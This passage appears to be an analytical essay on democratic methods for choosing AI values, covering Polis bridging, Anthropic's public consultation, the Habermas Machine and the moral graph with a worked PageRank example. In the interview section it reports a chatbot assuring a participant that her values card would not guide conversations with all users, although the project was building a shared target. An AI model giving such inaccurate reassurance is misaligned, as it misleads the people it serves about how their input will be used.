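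If the developer writes the list of rights itself, it is again choosing everyone's values. Adopting a list written by others, such as a human rights treaty, would be less arbitrary, though the developer's staff would still have to interpret it. They could publish each interpretation and let an outside body overrule them. Developers and their partners already impose limits that no participant voted on, such as the removal of hateful statements from the Anthropic project. That removal was sensible, but it shows that a developer is probably mistaken if it claims to have added nothing to the public's values.

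### Vague statements and hard cases

Statements can win broad support because they commit nobody to anything. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, list several from Anthropic's consultation, including that the AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing. They ask whether two people who approve of such a statement have any value in common. The same happens among experts. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. The guidelines converged on five principles, including justice and privacy, but differed substantially on what the principles meant and how to apply them.

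A developer can respond by asking about trade-offs or particular cases. Almost everyone would agree that an assistant should be honest and kind, but they might disagree about whether it should tell a grieving son, if he asks, that doctors could have caught his mother's illness earlier. If 90% of each group approves of the general statement but only half of each group accepts any given answer to the son, the developer should not treat the 90% as a consensus about his case. The AI agents quickly agreed on open-ended policy texts and had to give something up only when they divided a budget, which suggests how much the format matters.

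Widely agreed statements can still be specific. In 2018, residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss how to improve their area. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, lists the ten statements with the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes, and most are specific. Residents voted 509 to 23 that local officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it, and 606 to 25 that the municipal utility should offer them internet service.

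Asking about hard cases only partly answers this objection. It prevents a developer from mistaking agreement on a slogan for a consensus, but it usually reduces agreement, so it doesn't tell the assistant what to say to the son.

### Hidden conflict

Connor, an anthropologist at Leiden University, studied public talks, papers and interviews by the makers of Polis, and argues that they have changed the meaning of consensus. In the tradition of Habermas, citizens create a consensus by arguing with one another. The makers of Polis treat it as a pattern that already exists in people's opinions and that software can find. In a 2018 talk, one of the founders described political manoeuvring and backroom deals as things to strip away to reveal common ground. Connor objects that this view treats conflict as noise, when conflict is often what politics is about.

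Her most striking evidence comes from an experiment in which the Polis team had Anthropic's model Claude write statements likely to win agreement in Bowling Green. One called for better planning because "making the community more livable, walkable, and connected would benefit everyone." The residents had complained about price gouging by cable companies and about property developers who were "calling the shots". Claude's statements mentioned neither complaint, and often left improvements to an unspecified "we".

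This is good evidence of what a language model can leave out, but weaker evidence against bridging. The complaints were among the most widely supported statements, so voting on Polis revealed the conflict with officials and companies. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets six drafts that Claude based on its own general summary against the ten most popular of 896 human statements. The Polis team never tested the drafts on residents.

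The worry about entrenching the present order is harder to answer, and it applies no matter who writes the statements. Requiring consensus for change favours whatever is already in place. Suppose an assistant stores every conversation. A rule against this gets 90% approval in one group and 45% in another, whose members like the personalised service. A rule in favour of it gets 10% and 55%. Neither rule has majority support in both groups, so the assistant keeps storing everything, a policy that only the company chose.

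The developer can reduce this advantage by putting the assistant's current behaviour to the same vote as the alternatives. If nothing passes, the developer could let each user choose, at least where the choice affects nobody else. It should also publish the statements that failed and which groups opposed them, so the public can see the conflict.

### Votes without reasons

Voting on short statements also leaves out the exchange of reasons that makes a process deliberative. Connor describes a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one trial, partly over data protection. Its leader saw no connection between the statements that Polis had identified as consensus, and believed that real consensus required people to talk in person. Edelman and colleagues make a related point about preferences in general. A ranking can show that one group puts free speech above content moderation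 and another does the opposite, but not that the first is worried about democratic debate and the second about people's safety. If the two groups knew each other's reasons, they might find a rule that addressed both concerns.

The makers of Polis defend counting votes on the practical ground that it includes many people who would never join an argument, since most social media users only read and few write. AI mediation has a fuller defence, because participants in the Habermas Machine study ended up less divided and also often reported learning about other people's views, according to Tessler and colleagues.

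Whether this is enough depends on why reasons matter. If they matter because they help people reconsider, a machine that summarises everyone's opinions can work reasonably well. But if they matter because a person who wants to impose a rule owes the others a justification, the Habermas Machine only partly provides one, because its participants never address each other. They see what the group might accept, and must trust that the machine passed on the reasons. A developer could have small groups discuss the finalist statements before everyone votes. This would be slower, but people could answer each other.

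### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people need different values in different situations and that people's values improve with experience. They write that looking for the values that the most diverse people already share, as bridging does, would mean "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge." They propose instead to ask people which of two values is wiser in a given context, and to record the answers in a moral graph.

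By a value, they mean something a person looks for when making a choice and cares about for its own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend, you need one that is open, but what you value is that it suits an intimate conversation. The process has five steps:

1. A chatbot asks a participant how an AI should respond to a difficult prompt, then asks what they pay attention to in similar choices of their own. It turns the answers into a short description called a values card.
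2. The software merges cards that express the same value.
3. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and participants judge whether that person became wiser.
4. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context.
5. PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages, scores the values for each context.

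One prompt came from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework. Participants agreed that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because both values aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity serves it better. They did not agree on how to rank igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, which have different aims.

PageRank gives a value more credit when highly ranked values point to it. Suppose arrows run from values B and C to A, and from A to D. In the usual version of the algorithm, we can start each value with 0.15 points and let it pass on 85% of its total. B and C then have 0.15 each, A has 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.405, and D has 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405, or about 0.49. D ranks first even though only one arrow points to it and two point to A. A value that few people thought of can therefore come first if others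 recognise it as an improvement. But the method also treats D as wiser than B, although nobody was asked to compare them.

The team tried this with 500 Americans and three prompts, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, rose to the top of the PageRank scores as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the process can find expertise without choosing experts in advance. The evidence is thin, since it concerns one value and one prompt, and that value came up in only about 13 of the 60 relevant conversations (22%).

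The moral graph still depends on counting votes, because a majority has to approve each arrow. Each participant saw three stories, so there were at most 1,500 judgements, or an average of at most 15 per arrow. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing other participants a story with the same change reversed would help measure this effect.

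Interviews can hide conflict too. One participant began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot drafted a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this should apply only to Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card wouldn't guide its conversations with all users, although the project was designing a shared target for a model. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", a condition missing from the draft. The team argues that many conflicts disappear once people look past slogans to the underlying values. That may often be true, but her disagreement with other faiths was real.

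About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and it scored higher on every relevant survey question than two comparison studies on Polis, with 300 people each. Another 89% figure is harder to interpret because the main text gives it as the share who thought their value had ended up in a fair position, while an appendix gives it as the share who endorsed the wiser value over their own, which is a much stronger claim. Either way, these answers measure trust and perceived fairness, which a patient interviewer may earn regardless of how the answers are used. The team had not yet trained a model on the graph, and in 2025 Edelman and colleagues still described this family of approaches as mostly theoretical.

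Even if the graph did find wiser values, a developer would need a further reason to apply them to people who don't consider them wiser. A majority drawn entirely from one political side can create an arrow that lowers the rank of the other side's values. The developer could require a majority in each opinion group before adding an arrow, which would combine the question about wisdom with the protection that bridging gives the smaller side. This would probably remove some of the arrows on abortion, where guidance is hardest to find.
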